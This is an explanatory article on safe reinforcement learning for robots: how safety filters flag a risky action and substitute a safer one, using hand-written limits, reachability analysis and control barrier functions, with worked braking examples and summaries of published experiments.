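# Adjusting risky actions in robot learning: how an action is flagged and a safer one found

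## What does it mean to adjust a risky action?

Action adjustment is a family of safety methods for robots that learn. A learning robot chooses a new movement many times a second, and some of these movements would cause a collision, a fall or a broken part. An action-adjustment method checks each movement before the robot carries it out and, if the movement looks too dangerous, replaces it with another. The methods draw on control engineering, where people write equations of motion and prove properties of them, and on machine learning, where people train neural networks on data and measure how well they work.

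Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. At each time step the robot is in a *state*, a list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings, and it takes an *action*. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, and is now usually a neural network. *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kiemel, 2024), a doctoral dissertation from Karlsruhe, gives the example of a robot arm that has to follow a path while keeping a ball balanced on a plate. The state contains the motion of the arm's joints, the position and velocity of the ball, and the next points on the path. The action determines how the joints move until the next decision. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the action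 served the task, and the learning algorithm changes the network to increase the total reward over time.

An algorithm can find good actions only by trying unfamiliar ones, which researchers call *exploration*. In practice, the network assigns probabilities to a range of possible actions, and the robot draws one at random. Training also usually begins with random network parameters, so the first movements are close to arbitrary. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warned that this kind of exploration wastes time on irrelevant parts of the problem and can lead to damage or injury. Many groups avoid physical damage during training by using a simulator, but a simulator never matches the real workplace exactly, and Kiemel points out that moving from one to the other can make safety violations more likely.

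### Changing the objective or changing the action

The obvious remedy is to punish accidents. A designer can attach a low reward to collisions, or end the practice run at the first one so that the robot earns no further reward. Some algorithms instead optimise for the worst outcome rather than the average one. Kiemel gives the example of a robot choosing between a fast route that occasionally ends in a collision and a slow route that never does. An algorithm that optimises for the average outcome would pick the fast route, while one that optimises for the worst would pick the slow route. Other algorithms add a term for risk to the quantity being maximised, or limit the expected harm. García and Fernández classify all of these as changes to the optimisation criterion, and separate them from methods that keep the criterion and change how the robot explores.

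A penalty changes the policy only after the robot has incurred it, so it cannot prevent the first collisions of a network that starts from random parameters. Kiemel makes this objection both to penalties in the reward and to changes in the training objective. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, also object that methods of this kind assume the robot learns to be safe by experiencing safety violations. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not on a real arm with a person standing next to it.

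Adjusting the actions themselves can work from the first step because it doesn't depend on the policy having improved. But as Kiemel also notes, the check needs some knowledge of what is dangerous, and if that knowledge comes from data, someone must first collect the data without damaging the robot.

The two approaches also tend to go with different kinds of safety rule. Researchers often write safety into a learning problem by giving each step a cost $C$ next to its reward. A *cumulative* constraint then limits the expected total,

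$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, C(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}, s_{t+k+1})\right] \le c,$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $\gamma$ a factor between 0 and 1 that can make later costs count for less. Battery use is the standard example. A mobile robot may spend heavily on one stretch and save on the next, as long as the total stays within what the battery holds. An *instantaneous* constraint, $C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le c$, has to hold at every single step.

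Collisions belong with the second kind, since a hundred careful steps do not undo one crash. If each run stops at its first collision, an algorithm can meet a cumulative limit of 0.1 expected collisions per run and still crash in one run out of ten.

Assigning the cost of a collision to the step on which it happens is awkward, though, because an earlier step often made the collision unavoidable. Kiemel instead interprets the cost of a step as a *risk*, the probability that the action causes a safety violation later. Most methods in this field try to estimate that probability.

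### Two steps and a switching rule

Adjusting an action involves two sub-problems, as Kiemel sets them out. First, identify an action as potentially risky. Second, find a less risky alternative.

The first requires knowledge about the environment, and Kiemel lists four sources. An engineer can write a safety rule for the particular task or supply a dynamics model, meaning equations that predict how the robot moves. The system can run the proposed action in a background physics simulator before the robot executes it, or learn from data collected in the environment which actions led to trouble.

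The system can find an alternative action in three ways. It can solve an optimisation problem, typically to find the allowed action closest to the proposed one. It can use a safe controller from model-based control. Or it can hand over to a *backup policy* designed solely to keep the robot safe, which other sources call a fallback, failsafe or recovery policy. These methods can be combined fairly freely with different sources of knowledge for flagging actions. For example, a network trained on data can flag an action and a hand-designed braking manoeuvre can replace it.

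The simplest way to join the two steps is a switch. Call the policy that pursues the robot's job the *task policy*. At each time step it proposes an action, and the system estimates that action's risk $Q$ and compares it with a fixed *risk threshold* $q$:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le q \\ a_t^{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

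If the risk is at most the threshold, the robot executes the action the task policy proposed. If the risk is higher, the robot instead executes the backup policy's action, called the *substitute*.

The best threshold depends on how predictable the surroundings are. If everything moves in a known way and the check is exact, the risk of an action is either 0 or 1 and the threshold hardly matters. When people or loose objects move unpredictably, most risks lie between 0 and 1. Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, describe the resulting trade-off between the number of adjusted actions and the average time until a collision. A strict threshold improves safety but raises the *adjustment rate*, the share of proposed actions that the system changes, and a robot whose actions are often changed may have trouble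 learning or finishing its task.

The rule compares the task action with a threshold, not with the backup action. If the backup policy is bad in part of the workspace, the rule will still hand control to it there, and the robot may end up worse off than if it had taken the task action. Correctly flagging an action therefore doesn't ensure that the replacement is safer, so that has to be established separately.

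### Why the next step is not enough

A small constructed example shows why it is not enough to check an action for a collision during the next time step.

The tip of a robot arm is 0.14 m from a fixed obstacle and moving toward it at 0.7 m/s. The tip can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and a new action is chosen every 0.1 s. The task policy's next action is to accelerate toward the obstacle at the full 2 m/s². Over the next 0.1 s the tip travels 0.7 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.08 m, which leaves it 0.06 m from the obstacle and moving at 0.9 m/s. It hasn't touched the obstacle, so a check that covers only this step allows the action.

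But the arm can no longer stop in time. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, here 0.9² / 4, or about 0.20 m, and only 0.06 m is left. Before the action, the stopping distance was 0.7² / 4, or about 0.12 m, which fit within the 0.14 m then available. One step of acceleration has made it impossible to stop in time, and no later check can undo that.

Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, calls a state an *inevitable collision state* if a collision will eventually happen no matter what the robot does from there. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, make the same distinction by separating states that are not yet failures from the *safe set*, the states from which the robot can avoid failure for all future time. A drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it hasn't crashed yet, but it is already outside the safe set.

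So the check has to look further ahead, and how far it looks is its *horizon*. Fraichard proposed that a robot that decides its own motion should consider its own dynamics, consider how the objects around it will move, and reason over an infinite horizon. The third criterion is needed because a robot that looks ahead for a fixed time may accept an action that leads to an unavoidable collision just after that time. A longer fixed horizon has the same problem, because with moving obstacles the collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future.

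If the obstacle moves towards the arm at speed $v_b$, the arm has to brake and then back away until it matches that speed, which increases the gap it needs in Fraichard's formula to $(v + v_b)^2/2a$. In the example, if the obstacle moves at just 0.1 m/s, the arm needs a starting gap of 0.8² / 4 = 0.16 m but has only 0.14 m, so a collision was already unavoidable before the task policy proposed an action.

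In a footnote, Fraichard allows the otherwise infinite horizon to end when the robot reaches its goal state, provided that state is safe. Kiemel and colleagues define a *safe goal state* as one in which the robot knows a safe continuation. The most common case is standing still where nothing else moves. With fixed obstacles, a horizon as long as the stopping time is therefore enough. In the example, the check has to cover the 0.1 s of the proposed action and the 0.45 s the arm needs to brake from 0.9 m/s, or 0.55 s in all.

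The demand for permanent safety is much harder to meet when a robot has no place to stop safely. In one of the environments Kiemel and colleagues used to test their method, balls fly at the arm from random directions and no state is safe for good. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, which approximates the set of states a robot can remain in, states that ensuring safety forever is impossible in general and reports managing it in two special cases. Fraichard also used milder wording in a later article on self-driving vehicles, which endorses reasoning over "an appropriate time horizon".

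Fraichard also raised an empirical objection to his own criteria in the 2007 paper. He examined museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had worked in crowds for long periods, and all of them broke at least one criterion. The guide robots treated a walking visitor as a stationary object, and the wheelchair accounted for people's speed but ignored collisions beyond a set time. Yet none had a noticeable collision problem. Fraichard conjectured, but did not test, that people had been avoiding the robots. This is plausible, so a lack of collisions among attentive adults is only weak evidence that a robot is safe, since the people may have done most of the avoiding.

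To predict the effects of an action more than one step ahead, the check has to assume something about what the robot will do next. Suppose the arm in the earlier example brakes at the first step instead. After 0.1 s it is 0.08 m from the obstacle, moving at 0.5 m/s, and needs about 0.06 m to stop. If it keeps braking, it stops short of the obstacle. If it returns to full acceleration for one step, it is 0.02 m away at 0.7 m/s, and a collision is certain. The risk of the same first action is therefore 0 or 1, depending on what the robot does next.

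Risk is therefore relative to a policy, and Kiemel distinguishes two conventions for estimating it. The first assumes that the backup policy takes over right after the action, and the second that the robot continues its current mix of task and backup actions, as set by the switching rule. Under the second convention, the estimate becomes outdated whenever training changes the task policy, so the system has to keep updating it. Under the first, engineers can reuse the estimate across tasks if the backup policy is fixed.

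Whether an action is flagged as risky can also depend on how well the robot can find a safer one. If "risky" means that the backup policy could not rescue the robot afterwards, then a less capable backup policy makes more actions risky. Kiemel and colleagues likewise note that the better a method is at finding safe continuations, the fewer actions it has to adjust.

### The safety filter and its guarantee

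Engineers call the complete mechanism a *safety filter*. Hsu and colleagues describe it as an automatic process that watches a running autonomous system and modifies its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. They divide it into three parts: the *monitor* checks whether a proposed action is safe, the *fallback* is the backup policy, and the *intervention scheme* determines what the robot executes when the monitor flags the proposed action as unsafe.

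Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compare the switching rule with intervention schemes that search for the closest action that still passes the check. In principle, a switch that acts only at the boundary of the safe set restricts the task policy least. But if the task policy keeps steering the robot towards that boundary, control switches back and forth and the robot jerks. The closest-action search gives a smoother correction but requires solving an optimisation problem at every decision.

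Under any scheme, a filter can allow an action that leaves the robot with no allowed action at the next step. Kiemel and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier method that kept an arm away from obstacles by placing several limits on its motion at once, because those limits can conflict and leave no solution. *Recursive feasibility* rules this problem out by guaranteeing that a safe action now always leaves a safe action available at the next step.

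A filter can get this property from its fallback. The monitor approves an action only if the fallback could keep the robot safe starting from wherever the action leads. If the next proposal fails the check, the fallback is therefore still available, and the same argument applies at every later step. Hsu and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe for all time if the fallback passes the monitor's check at the start and the intervention scheme never lets through an action that fails the check while the fallback would pass it. The fallback has to remain available, but it may never run.

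The theorem holds for every task policy, so a network with random parameters at the start of training is protected as well as a fully trained one. Penalties in the reward could not offer this protection. The theorem also lets engineers build the filter without knowing the task, and train the task policy without teaching it safety.

Safety depends heavily on these conditions, though. The robot must begin in a state from which the fallback succeeds, so no filter would have saved the arm from the obstacle that was already creeping towards it. The monitor must also predict accurately whether the fallback will keep the system safe. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) stresses that the fallback itself can be arbitrary as long as this prediction is accurate. A mediocre fallback reduces performance if the monitor is accurate, but robots can be damaged even with an excellent fallback if the monitor overestimates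 its safety.

A monitor is correct only under assumptions about the world, such as a limit on how fast people walk or how hard the wind blows. Hsu and colleagues distinguish guarantees that hold for every disturbance within such a limit from guarantees that hold with a stated probability. A probabilistic guarantee may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner that occasionally bumps into something. Hsu and colleagues are much less comfortable with this kind of guarantee for cars, where the rare events it leaves out can be fatal.

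Safety alone is easy to achieve. A robot that stands still among fixed obstacles is safe forever, but Hsu and colleagues note that it would not satisfy some customers. The best possible filter would override only the actions that take the robot out of the largest safe set. Nobody can compute that set for most robots of practical interest, so working filters use a smaller safe set or an estimate. Filters that use a smaller set stop some harmless actions, and those that use an estimate may also let through a few harmful ones.

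## Which risky actions can a hand-written rule catch?

The simplest way to flag an action is with a rule that an engineer writes for a particular robot and task. The rule compares a few quantities, such as position, speed or torque, with fixed limits. It needs no training data and little computation, but it catches only dangers that the engineer thought of and could express in terms of what the robot measures.

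### Limits on place, speed and force

The crudest rule keeps the robot inside a region that someone has cleared. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016) trained real arms by trial and error and confined the end of the arm to an imaginary sphere. According to Kiemel, the network's action normally sets the joint speeds, but if those speeds would carry the end of the arm out of the sphere, the system changes the action to keep the end of the arm inside. The rule doesn't cover the elbow or obstacles inside the sphere.

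Robots that pick objects out of a bin use a similar rule. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes grasping systems that choose each action by sampling candidates. The systems use a geometric model of the arm and its surroundings to reject every candidate outside the volume above the bin, and they also cap the arm's speed. They then choose from the remaining candidates, so they need no separate step to find a safer action.

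The geometric model doesn't include the objects in the bin, so the arm can still press down hard on one of them. Ibarz and colleagues therefore add a force sensor at the end of the arm that stops the motion on impact. They consider the combination workable for quasi-static tasks, roughly those where little happens once the arm stops. Walking is not such a task, because a robot that freezes mid-step falls over.

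Rules of this kind are also common outside research on learning. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, list speed limits, torque limits and "virtual fences" among the usual software protections, alongside hardware such as emergency stop buttons and shock-absorbing joints. A cap on speed or torque mostly makes a collision less harmful, but doesn't help the robot predict one.

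Position limits are of little use when a task requires pressing on something. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out that commanding a position slightly inside a stiff surface produces a large force, even though the arm barely moves. For grinding, inserting or massaging, they define safety by limits on the force, its rate of change and its impulse, with separate limits for fragile surfaces.

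### Slowing down near an obstacle

A fixed speed limit has to be low enough for the most dangerous spot in the workspace, which makes the robot slow everywhere else. In 1987 Faverjon and Tournassoud proposed a limit that depends on distance. Let $d$ be the distance between a point on the robot and the nearest obstacle, and $\dot d$ the rate at which it changes, which is negative when the two approach each other. The rule requires

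$$\dot d \;\ge\; -\,\xi\,\frac{d-d_s}{d_i-d_s} \qquad \text{whenever } d < d_i.$$

Beyond the *influence distance* $d_i$, the robot's approach speed is not limited. At $d_i$ the robot may approach at up to speed $\xi$, and this limit falls linearly to zero at the *safety distance* $d_s$. Closer than $d_s$, the right-hand side becomes positive and the robot has to back away.

The rule needs only distances and speeds. Its main weakness is that it doesn't account for how heavy the arm is or how hard it can brake. In the braking example, the arm is 0.14 m from the obstacle and approaching at 0.7 m/s. With a safety distance of 0.05 m, an influence distance of 0.25 m and $\xi$ set to 0.5 m/s, the permitted approach speed is 0.5 × 0.09 / 0.20 = 0.225 m/s. But in one step of 0.1 s, the arm can only slow to 0.5 m/s.

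The rule correctly flags the proposed acceleration, but it also flags everything else the arm can do, including full braking. Full braking would have stopped the arm about 0.02 m short of the obstacle, inside the safety distance but without a collision. An optimiser that searches for the closest permitted action finds none, and the rule does not rank braking above accelerating.

The missing condition, which Kiemel states, is that the arm must be physically able to reach the speed the rule requires. Better settings can ensure this in simple cases. An arm that follows the limit exactly brakes hardest at the influence distance, where it decelerates at $\xi^2/(d_i-d_s)$. With the settings above, this is 1.25 m/s², well within the arm's limit of 2 m/s², so an arm that arrives at 0.5 m/s or less can obey the rule throughout its approach. The problem arose because the arm arrived at 0.7 m/s. To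 allow that speed, an engineer could raise $\xi$ to 0.7 m/s and the influence distance to at least 0.05 + 0.7²/2 ≈ 0.30 m, plus a little for the delay between decisions.

This repair needs 0.245 m between the two distances, twice the arm's real stopping distance, because the linear limit makes the arm brake hard at first and then more and more gently. The engineer also has to know the maximum deceleration, which on a real arm changes with posture and load, so the rule now depends on the arm's dynamics.

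### The distance rule on an industrial arm

In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) built the distance rule into a learning system for the UR5, a six-joint industrial arm. The arm had to reach a point without touching an obstacle, its surroundings or itself. The neural network's final layer, also called OptLayer, replaces each proposed action with the closest one that satisfies all the limits.

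Of the 56 limits, 20 were distance rules for pairs such as the elbow and the obstacle. The other 36 restricted the position, speed and torque of the joints. Writing these could mostly be automated because manufacturers often publish the figures in a standard file format. The torque limits require equations of motion, since the torque a movement needs depends on the masses being moved. The torque limits also restrict how hard the arm can brake, so they can conflict with the distance rule, as the example shows.

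Pham and colleagues first tested penalties alone, on a simulated two-joint arm. With a small collision penalty, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, and with a penalty fifty times larger, it stayed near its starting pose instead of reaching for the targets. In simulation with the six-joint arm, the network trained without OptLayer learned to reach the target in 7,000 runs but didn't effectively learn to avoid collisions, while with OptLayer there were no collisions.

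The layer took about 4 milliseconds per step. Its best variant also sped up learning because the algorithm learned from both the proposed and the corrected actions. The algorithm reached a set level of reward after 3,250 runs instead of 5,350. When it learned from the corrected actions alone, the arm never learned to reach.

On the real arm, the network trained without OptLayer reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon over. The network trained with OptLayer, which was still active, reached the target without touching the balloon. Pham and colleagues then trained a network from scratch on the real arm, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm never hit the cake in six hours.

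This is good evidence that the distance rule can protect an untrained network. But the target and obstacle stayed still in the training with the cake, and in the other tests on the real arm a camera tracked them by printed markers. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are only as good as the perception system that supplies the distances, and that safety limits are hard to write down when the robot's dynamics are uncertain.

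### When is a walking robot about to fall?

A legged robot has no obstacle from which to measure a distance, so an engineer has to describe what the start of a fall looks like. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, did this for four-legged robots. For the simulated Laikago, which weighs 24 kg, a recovery policy takes over when at least one of these conditions holds:

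- the body is lower than 0.4 m or higher than 0.55 m
- it rolls or pitches by more than 0.26 radians, about 15 degrees
- it moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s
- it rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second.

For the smaller A1 robot, they changed the height range to 0.2–0.3 m and kept the rest. They took the initial limits from a theory of where a robot must place its feet to regain balance, then tuned them on the real A1 by running a random policy and checking that the robot did not fall.

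This rule checks the state the robot has reached, not the action it proposes. The rule responds only after the risky action has happened, so the limits must leave enough margin for the recovery policy to save the robot.

Yang and colleagues trained the recovery policy in simulation before the task policy. They pushed the robot at random and rewarded it for standing level and still at a height of 0.45 m. The policy chose the timing of the steps, and a conventional controller turned this into motor torques. On the real robot, they used a version of that controller tuned in simulation, without the learned policy, because it worked better. They suggest this is because it has fewer adjustable parameters and so is less affected by differences between simulation and reality.

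The system also needs a rule for handing control back. If the task policy resumes as soon as the robot is inside the limits, the robot may leave them again immediately. In simulation, Yang and colleagues used a simplified model of the robot's body to predict the next 0.16 s under the task policy, and handed control back only if the robot was predicted to stay within the limits. The real robot had too little computing power for this, so once a fixed limit triggered the recovery controller, it ran for one second before handing control back.

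The robot learned three skills on hardware. In 45 minutes of training it learned to walk using 34% less energy than its standard trot, and in 29 minutes it learned to place its feet 40.9% closer together. It did not fall while learning either skill. In 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs, it fell fewer than five times and managed up to four hops in a row, compared with two before training.

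Yang and colleagues left most competing methods out of the hardware tests because these could not collect even ten runs without a fall. They included one, Recovery RL, which uses a learned estimate of risk to decide when to intervene. Early in the narrow-walking task, the robot did not fall with either method, but the learned estimate triggered an intervention in 75.6% of steps and the hand-written limits in 6.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the estimate's training on a simulated policy designed to cause falls, so the comparison doesn't show that rules work better than learned estimates in general.

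The rule also had a weakness in the two-leg task. The recovery controller controlled the robot for about 82.5% of the steps at first and still for 67.5% at the end, whereas in energy-efficient walking its share fell from 20% to almost zero. Limits based on normal walking will flag many of the movements a robot needs to balance on two legs.

Tighter limits can reduce performance without clearly improving safety. In the simulated narrow-walking task, Yang and colleagues halved the permitted sideways speed and roll rate. Average falls during training dropped from 335 to 275, but the recovery policy intervened about twice as often and the final reward fell from 1,575 to 677. The loss in performance is clear, but the safety gain is uncertain because the number of falls varied so much between training runs.

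### Rules about what the objects are

None of these rules can distinguish a cup of water from a dry sponge. Carrying either over a laptop involves no collision, excessive force or unusual speed, but only the water can ruin it. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, generate rules for such cases automatically.

Their system builds a three-dimensional map from camera images and labels each object in it. It then queries a large language model, GPT-4o, about whether it is unsafe to hold the gripped object above, under or around each object in the scene, whether the arm should approach more slowly, and whether the gripper may rotate. If the output is that water must not pass above a laptop, the system extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and treats the result as a forbidden region. As with the distance rule, the permitted approach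 speed falls near the boundary, and it falls further if the model's output calls for caution.

Brunke and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that people controlled remotely. They measured the share of time steps in which the arm broke at least one limit, with no filter, with a filter for geometric limits only, and with the full semantic filter.

| Held object | Scene | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
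|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Laptop, books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Knife | Balloons, paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The geometric filter was enough for the sponge but missed most of the violations with the water and the candle. In a kitchen, the semantic filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove.

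The zeros in the last column show that the arm obeyed the rules the language model had produced, but not that those rules were correct. Brunke and colleagues tested that separately, using more than 50 hand-labelled constraints. When they asked the model about one pair of objects at a time, it found 99% of the constraints, but only 60% of those it produced were correct, so the filter will block some harmless movements. The model could do worse on new scenes, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until the results on this dataset were good enough.

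The rules don't cover every danger. The system labels each object with the closest match from a fixed list of categories, so an object missing from the list gets a wrong label and possibly the wrong rule. The scenes were static apart from what the robot moved. The rule against tilting a cup is a penalty that the optimiser weighs against following the command, so it discourages spilling but doesn't rule it out. The method also assumes that the arm can reach any commanded joint speed instantly, an assumption that failed in the braking example.

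Rules about force are harder to derive from language. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system could turn an instruction such as "do not exceed 5 N on cable" into a formal limit and enforce it during execution. But they report that current models still misjudge which force, region or tolerance such an instruction refers to, and they attribute this partly to a shortage of recorded failures and near misses in contact tasks.

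## How does a dynamics model show that an action is unsafe?

A computer can use equations for the robot's motion to work out whether the robot could still avoid a failure after the proposed action. With a hand-written rule, an engineer instead sets the limits by judging where danger begins.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the form that such tests share. A safety function $\varphi(s,a)$ equals 1 if the system can verify action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. To verify an action, the system usually calculates a set containing every state the action could lead to, then checks that all of these states are safe and that each leaves at least one action that would also pass. The calculated set may be larger than the true one but never smaller, so the test rejects some harmless actions but never approves a harmful one, as long as the model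 covers everything that can happen in reality.

### A game against the worst disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates the safe set itself. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used it to protect a flying robot while it learned. In this method the dynamics take the form

$$\dot s = f(s, a, w),$$

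where $w$ is a *disturbance* that stands for everything the equations leave out, such as wind or friction. Nobody knows $w$ exactly, but the engineer assumes that it stays within a bound. A second function, $l(s)$, measures the margin to failure and is negative once the robot has failed. For the arm in the braking example, $l$ is the distance to the obstacle.

The method treats safety as a game between two players. The controller tries to keep the margin large, and the disturbance tries to make it small. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that ever occurs when both play perfectly from state $s$:

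$$V(s) = \inf_{w}\;\sup_{a}\;\inf_{t \ge 0}\; l\big(s(t)\big).$$

The disturbance may depend on the controller's actions so far, but not on its future actions. If $V(s)$ is at least zero, the controller can prevent failure under any disturbance within the bound. If $V(s)$ is negative, the worst disturbance can force a failure.

In the braking example, the obstacle is fixed and there is no disturbance, so the controller's best option is to brake fully. The distance to the obstacle is then smallest when the arm stops, which gives $V = d - v^2/4$ for distance $d$, speed $v$ and a maximum deceleration of 2 m/s². At 0.14 m and 0.7 m/s, $V$ is 0.0175 m, so the arm can stop 1.75 cm short of the obstacle. After 0.1 s of full acceleration, the arm is 0.06 m away and moving at 0.9 m/s, so $V$ is 0.06 − 0.9²/4 = −0.1425 m and the arm has left the safe set.

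A disturbance shrinks the safe set. Suppose an unmodelled force could push the arm towards the obstacle at up to 0.5 m/s². The arm's guaranteed braking is then only 1.5 m/s², and $V$ at the start becomes 0.14 − 0.7²/3, or about −0.02 m. Under this assumption, the arm was already unsafe before the task policy proposed an action.

Most robots have no such simple formula, so a computer finds $V$ numerically on a grid of states. It sets $V$ equal to $l$ at the end of a time horizon $T$ and works backwards by solving

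$$0 = \min\left\{\, l(s) - V(s,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{a}\min_{w}\, \frac{\partial V}{\partial s}\, f(s,a,w) \right\}.$$

The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding the current margin. The second describes how $V$ changes under the best action and the worst disturbance. As the horizon grows, $V$ inside the safe set stops changing, and the result then holds for all time.

The same calculation also produces a backup policy, which always takes the action that raises $V$ fastest under the worst disturbance. Fisac and colleagues let the learned policy act while $V$ is positive and switch to the backup policy when $V$ reaches zero. They store $V$ and the backup policy as tables, so a check during flight is a quick look-up.

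This rule uses the value of $V$ at the robot's current state, so it works only if the backup policy can take over the moment the robot reaches the boundary. The arm in the braking example chooses an action only every 0.1 s. $V$ is still positive when the task policy proposes to accelerate, so the rule would allow it. A robot that chooses actions at intervals has to evaluate $V$ at the state the proposed action leads to.

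Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that had to learn to follow a changing target altitude. The model had two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s². The learned controller's parameters all started at zero, so it first let the quadrotor fall. Near the floor, the backup policy applied full thrust and the quadrotor hovered.

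The quadrotor never crashed, but for a while control switched rapidly between the learned controller and the backup policy. This slowed learning, because the data contained little information about how the learned controller would behave on its own. After about 40 seconds the quadrotor managed to climb towards the target, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the target. By then the backup policy intervened only during steep descents.

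### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

A *control barrier function* (CBF) restricts the action before the robot reaches the boundary. Let $h(s)$ be a function that is non-negative on the set where the robot must stay. In continuous time, an action passes if

$$\dot h(s,a) \;\ge\; -\,\alpha\, h(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a rate chosen by the engineer. When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. When $h$ is zero, it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts inside the set and always obeys the condition never leaves it. For $h$ to count as a valid CBF, every state in the set must offer at least one action that the robot can physically carry out and that satisfies the condition.

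Positive values mean safety here, as they did for $V$. Some sources reverse the sign, and others use a different threshold; for example, they treat a state as safe when the function is at most 1.

The value from the reachability calculation can serve as $h$ in the braking example, so $h = d - v^2/4$. The action $a$ is the acceleration towards the obstacle. The distance falls at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $a$, so

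$$\dot h = -v - \tfrac{v}{2}\,a.$$

With $d$ = 0.14 m, $v$ = 0.7 m/s and a rate of 5 per second, the condition becomes

$$-0.7 - 0.35\,a \;\ge\; -5 \times 0.0175 = -0.0875, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \le -1.75 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The arm has to brake at 1.75 m/s² or harder, so the proposed acceleration of +2 m/s² is not permitted. Full braking is permitted at every speed because it leaves $h$ unchanged. The arm therefore always has a permitted action, which makes $h$ valid.

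The distance rule of Faverjon and Tournassoud has the same form, with $h = d - d_s$ and $\alpha = \xi/(d_i - d_s)$. But this $h$ does not depend on speed. Its rate of change is $-v$, and an arm that controls its acceleration cannot change $v$ instantly, which is why the rule rejected even full braking.

The rate $\alpha$ also matters. At 20 per second, the condition would require braking of at least 1 m/s². If the arm braked at just that rate for one 0.1 s step, it would end up 0.075 m from the obstacle, moving at 0.6 m/s and needing 0.09 m to stop. The condition held when it was checked but not throughout the step. At 5 per second, the gentlest permitted braking leaves the arm about 1 cm more than it needs to stop.

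A version for robots that act in steps avoids this problem by evaluating $h$ after the step:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

With $\eta = 1$ the robot only has to stay in the set, and with $\eta = 0$ the margin must not shrink. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) used this form to protect a policy during training. They present their method as the first to combine CBFs with model-free reinforcement learning algorithms.

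The dynamics model does not need to be accurate, because the system learns the model's errors from data with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from measurements. Each time the robot moves, the difference between the predicted and the observed state gives one measurement of the model's error. From these measurements, the Gaussian process calculates a mean error $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for every state $s$. The standard deviation is small near states the robot has visited and grows further away from them.

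Cheng and colleagues then test the action against a pessimistic estimate. They use functions of the form $h(s) = p^{\top}s + q$, and an action passes if

$$h\big(\hat s_{t+1} + \mu(s_t)\big) - k\,|p|^{\top}\sigma(s_t) \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the state the model predicts and $k$ sets the level of caution. With $k = 2$, the interval contains the true error about 95% of the time. If an action fails, a small optimisation problem finds the least correction that satisfies the condition. If the motors are too weak for any correction to satisfy it, the optimiser accepts the smallest violation, and the guarantee then covers only a larger set around the intended one.

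One test used a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright, staying within 1 radian of vertical. The model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. With the CBF, the pendulum stayed within the limit throughout training, while the same learning algorithms without the CBF went far past it. At first, the CBF held the pendulum at the edge of the permitted range. By the end of training, the policy's own actions were safe and the correction had fallen to zero.

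In the second test, a simulated car learned to save fuel while driving in a line of five cars. It had a crude model of its own motion and of the neighbouring drivers. With the CBF, it always kept at least 2 m from the cars around it, whereas almost every run without the CBF included a collision. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good driving policy, but the CBF still kept the car safe.

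Cheng and colleagues supplied $h$ themselves in both tests, and they describe the assumption that a valid $h$ is available as significant. Finding one was easy for the pendulum and the cars, but for a complicated robot it can require as much computation as reachability. The straight-line form they use for $h$ also excludes the stopping-distance formula, which depends on the square of the speed.

### Enclosing everything a person could do

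Nobody has equations that predict how a person will move next, but an engineer can assume a maximum speed. *Set-based reachability* uses such limits to enclose every place the person could be. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses this method in a shield for a six-joint arm beside a person at a workbench.

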